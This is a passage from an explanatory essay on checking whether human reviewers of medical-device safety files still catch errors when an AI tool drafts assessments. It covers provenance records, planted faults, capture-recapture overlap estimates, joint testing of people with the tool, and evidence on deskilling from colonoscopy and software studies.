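| Alarm too quiet | Reviewer, before she saw the tool's list; the tool also found it | Noise test, page 212 | Rated major; the tool had rated it minor |
| Electrical leak | Tool only | Leakage test, page 340 | Rejected, because the tool had confused two units |
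| Battery tested only at room temperature | Second reviewer, working from the file | Battery test, page 415 | Added; company must test in the cold |
| Software tests, pages 430–510 | No finding | None; only the tool processed these pages | Open until a person reads them |

The last row matters because it lists the pages that no person has read, which at least shows where a missed hazard could be. Recording the origins of the findings can't show this, because a missed hazard isn't among them. If the team had kept a record like this in the original pump case, the battery test would have been on that list, and the gap would have been visible before anyone signed.

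The record should also include the model version, the instructions and documents the model received, its unedited first draft, and its test results on comparable files. It should name the person who approved the arrangement and state how much time the reviewer had. An investigator could then find out who had the power to prevent an error, instead of starting with the person who signed the report.

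Records like this can mislead too. Reviewers may misremember what they checked, as some of the pilots did, so the software should log each step as it happens. Even then, a log showing that she opened page 415 doesn't prove that she understood it. If her manager uses the log to judge her performance, she may click through pages she has no time to read, or reject good suggestions to look independent. Letting only assessors and investigators see the log would weaken these incentives.

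Keeping the record also takes time. At three minutes each, 40 entries take two hours, half the time the pump reviewer had for the whole case. Software can fill in the page numbers, times and model versions, but she still has to write down why she accepted or rejected each finding, so her schedule has to allow for that work.

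## How can a review body check that it still catches errors?

To measure how many faults its reviewers catch, a review body needs cases whose faults it already knows, or two independent searches of the same case that it can compare. Both methods take work. A log of opened pages can't measure this, and the other figures that software collects automatically, such as how often reviewers override the tool and how long they take, are poor substitutes.

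### Why the easy figures mislead

The override rate is the share of tool assessments that reviewers change or reject. A low rate may mean the tool is good or the reviewers are inattentive. Suppose two panels each receive 200 draft verdicts from a tool and override four of them, a rate of 2 per cent. On panel A, the tool got four verdicts wrong and the reviewers corrected all four. On panel B, the tool got 20 wrong. The reviewers corrected one of those and overturned three that were right, so the panel issued 22 wrong verdicts.

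Setting a target for overrides would make the override rate a worse measure. If managers expect reviewers to change 5 per cent of assessments, reviewers can comply by changing "moderate" to "minor" where the change won't affect any decision. The rate is useful only if the review body knows which drafts were wrong. Panel A overrode all of its wrong drafts, while panel B overrode only 5 per cent of its wrong drafts.

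Review times don't show how many errors reviewers miss. A fall from three days to four hours may mean that the tool has taken over clerical work, or that nobody reads the file any more. Reviewers' own impressions are also doubtful evidence. In a study cited in AI Frontiers, software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 per cent faster. Reviewers are unlikely to judge their misses any better, since nobody tells them which faults they overlooked.

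### Planted threats at airports

Airports have a similar problem, because real bombs are too rare for anyone to judge a baggage screener by how many she finds. Many use threat image projection, software that inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the scan of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately tells her whether the software inserted it. Her hit rate is the share of inserted items she finds. Seeing threats more often should also help her detect them, because people are more likely to miss a target that rarely appears.

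In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) tested whether screeners' hit rates on inserted images predict how well they detect real prohibited items. They analysed nearly 1.2 million inserted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fictitious items also found more of the real ones. A hit rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a little under 50 per cent higher odds of detecting the real item in a covert test.

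However, the scores overstated how well screeners performed. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in the covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the inserted images. In an earlier study at an international airport, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Hit rates also rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the pictures. The data did not include false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score.

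Judging one person this way takes many images. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people instead of chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average hit rate was below 90 per cent. That is enough for comparing groups. For scores with consequences for individuals, the recommended minimum is 0.8, which took 214 images on average. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its reliability becomes

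k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This formula fitted the airport's data well. With ten images instead of 100, k is 0.1 and the reliability drops from 0.7 to about 0.19. If safety reviewers differ as much as screeners do, about four-fifths of the variation in their scores on ten planted faults would be due to chance.

### Planting faults in a safety review

A review body could hardly show each reviewer 200 planted faults a year, but it can pool the reviewers' results to measure the panel's detection rate. If reviewers find 70 of 100 planted faults, the true rate is probably between about 60 and 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 per cent, the body would need about 350 planted faults in each period.

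A review body can test the AI tool and the reviewer together by planting a fault in an applicant's file. For example, it could take the file of a pump it approved years ago and change the battery test so that it covers only room temperature. If the tool's summary omits this limit and the reviewer approves the pump, the body knows its procedure can miss such faults.

Planting an error in the tool's assessment tests how reviewers use the tool. The body can add a hazard that doesn't exist, lower a severity rating, or delete a real hazard from the list. Deletions are the most informative, because they show how much reviewers' ability to find a hazard drops after they read a list that omits it. Siddique had to assume a value for this drop when he compared tool-first and person-first review.

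The planted faults should resemble those that reviewers miss. Recalls, accident reports and faults found late in earlier reviews are good sources. A language model is a riskier source, since it may invent the kind of fault that a similar model easily finds. Anyone who changes a number must change it throughout the file, or the reviewer may notice the contradiction instead of the fault. The body should also include unaltered files so that it can count false alarms.

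A review body can also use planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose reviewers find 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70 per cent, and 21 real ones. If the real faults are equally hard to find, the file contains about 21 / 0.7 = 30 of them, so about nine remain. If the planted faults are easier to find, as they seem to be at airports, this estimate is too low. For example, if the reviewers found only half of the real faults, another 21 remain.

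### Estimating unseen faults from overlap

A review body can also estimate how many errors its reviewers miss without planting any, by comparing two searches of the same file. Biologists count animals this way, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. They catch some, tag and release them, then check how many animals in a second catch have tags.

Suppose people find 12 faults, the tool finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The tool has found 8 of the 12 faults that people found, or two-thirds. If it finds two-thirds of all faults, its ten findings are two-thirds of 15. In general, the estimated total is

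n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each search found and m is the number they share. Here that is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. The two lists together contain 14 different faults, so about one remains unseen.

This method works only if people and the tool search independently. If people read the tool's list first, and their 12 findings include all ten of the tool's, the formula gives 12 × 10 / 10 = 12, which suggests that no errors were missed. But the overlap is complete only because people started from the tool's findings. A body that normally uses tool-first review therefore has to have people review some files without seeing the tool's list before it can use this method.

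Even with separate searches, the estimate is too low if people and the tool tend to miss the same faults. Suppose a file has 100 faults and two checkers each find 80. If their errors are independent, they share 64 findings on average, and the formula correctly gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they share 72, and the estimate falls to 89. Their lists contain 88 different faults, so only one appears to be missing when 12 are. The search looks thorough because the easy faults appear on both lists, and a fault that neither checker can recognise doesn't affect any of the counts.

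Specialists can cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high, because a toxicologist and a statistician who concentrate on different chapters will share few findings. Software engineers have versions of the method that allow for differences between faults and between inspectors, according to *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018). But *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate, which is more than many review bodies assign to a file.

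With only two lists, the estimate for one file is sensitive to small changes in the number of shared faults. In the example with 12 and 10 findings, seven shared faults would give a total of 17 and nine would give 13. The number of shared faults also depends on a judgment about whether two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. Adding up the results from many files makes the estimate steadier. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the two-inspector method needs only the total number of faults found by each inspector alone and by both.

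If the lists share no defects, the formula divides by zero. A standard correction is (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to structured work with AI, applies it to a case in which one reviewer found nothing and the other found 12 defects, and gets an estimated total of 12. This estimate is not reassuring, because a reviewer who finds nothing provides no evidence about what the other one missed. A low estimate is weak evidence that the search is complete, though a high one is still a good reason to search again.

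### Testing people and the tool together

The nurse study's researchers call their approach Joint Activity Testing. They give people cases on which the AI performs well, moderately or badly, and report the results for each group of cases separately. They warn in AI Frontiers that average gains can hide rare but severe failures. The invented results below show how this can happen.

| Tool's assessment | Share of real cases | Faults found without the tool | Faults found with it |
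|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 70% | 85% |
| Mediocre | 15% | 70% | 72% |
| Wrong | 5% | 70% | 35% |
| Weighted average | | 70% | 81% |

The average rises by 11 points, but when the tool is wrong, reviewers find only half as many faults as before. If those are the cases that could kill people, the body may decide against the tool or require a full human reading for that type of case. A simple average of the three groups in the test, 64 per cent with the tool, would be just as misleading in the other direction, because the test includes far more wrong assessments than real work does.

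According to the researchers, every tool they tested this way had performed impressively alone, and every test revealed significant vulnerabilities. They developed and promote the method, so independent confirmation would be useful. They also argue that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from AI's mistakes. Experience did give the radiologists in the mammogram experiment some protection, but not enough to justify choosing senior reviewers instead of running the test.

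When a test reveals a failure, the supplier can patch the tool, for example by instructing it to include battery tests if it drops them. The researchers caution that no test covers every situation and that patches can create new faults, so they would put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A panel that passes these tests in its first year with a tool may fail them in its fifth if the reviewers lose skills they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

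In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

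When the tool was on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3 per cent. Comparing rates with the tool on and off only after its introduction would have suggested a gain of about three points, even though the doctors had found adenomas more often before they had the tool. The difference between that earlier rate and 25.3 per cent could be chance, but a review body should still measure its reviewers' performance before it introduces a tool, because it can't recover the baseline later.

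The study doesn't establish that AI caused the decline. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 in the second period, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with some 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, objects that the study didn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could strongly affect what they find.

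The later group of patients also included more men, which should have raised the rate, but was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for sex and age left the result almost unchanged. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall, so the doctors may have missed mainly less serious growths.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of a detection tool. It found no lasting drop in the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

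| | Before the tool | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's change from before to after was statistically significant. The two studies are compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the tool is gone. Their trial also can't exclude a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The inexperienced doctors had over a year between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning may have hidden a loss. Some of them also did few examinations at the end.

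A review body that uses its tool every week is more like the Polish centres. Its reviewers may lose even more skill, because the Polish doctors still searched the whole bowel themselves, whereas a reviewer who works from twelve-page summaries hardly practises reading a file. None of these studies measured that situation. The closest evidence may be a 2018 study of accountants, described in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*. The accountants had used automated software that didn't use AI for more than a decade, and when they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

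Reviewers can safely lose some skills. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, argue that people naturally redirect their attention when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. This becomes unsafe if an institution doesn't preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or misleading. For example, a reviewer can safely forget how to format a hazard table, but if she forgets what a complete battery test looks like, she won't notice that a summary lacks one.

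The letter recommends measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. A review body could have its reviewers read one in ten files in full before seeing any of the tool's output. These readings would also provide the independent searches needed for overlap estimates.

### How juniors learn

Junior reviewers may never acquire the skills that senior reviewers risk losing. Scientific American reports a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The group with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. The trial covered only one task, so it doesn't show how far people would fall behind over years of training.

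Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with a detection tool later did better on quality measures than doctors who trained without one. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

How much a trainee learns from a tool may depend on the type of help it gives. A box around a polyp gives her an example to study, while finished code spares her from working out the answer. A draft safety assessment seems closer to the finished code. A junior reviewer could instead practise on closed files whose faults the body already knows. She would write her own list of faults, then compare it with the tool's list and the known faults to learn which kinds the tool tends to miss.

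### What the checks cost

These checks take staff time. If reading a 600-page file takes 20 hours, a body that handles 200 such files a year and reads one in ten in full needs 400 hours a year, or roughly a quarter of a full-time post. Staff also have to prepare the planted faults, match the findings and score the results. Joint Activity Testing requires expertise and is slow and expensive compared with automated tests of the AI alone, as its developers acknowledge. A body that already rechecks a sample of cleared cases can save some effort by planting faults in that sample.

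Planted faults can also affect real decisions. Airports limit this risk because the inserted bomb doesn't exist, and a screener who reports it has to examine the bag again without it. In a live safety review, a fictitious fault could lead the body to demand a needless test or distrust the rest of an accurate file. Deleting a real hazard from the tool's list is much worse, because the body may approve a dangerous product if the reviewer misses the hazard. Deletions should therefore be limited to closed cases. If the body plants fictitious faults in live files, someone outside the panel should keep a list of them, remove them before sign-off and have a reviewer reread the affected pages.

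Finding a planted fault may also make reviewers relax too soon. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no fictitious item. This is one reason airports still need covert tests with real objects.

Reviewers may resent being tested in secret, especially if the results affect their careers. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their hit rates, but in the last half-year of the data no screener had seen enough images for their hit rate to reach a reliability of 0.9, the ideal level for decisions about individuals. Penalising a safety reviewer for missing three planted faults out of ten would be much harder to defend. It could also teach her to look for planted faults instead of judging the product. The body can tell reviewers in advance that it plants faults, and use the results to judge the tool, the schedule and the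 procedure. If most of the panel misses the same planted fault, one of these is a more likely cause than any one reviewer's carelessness.
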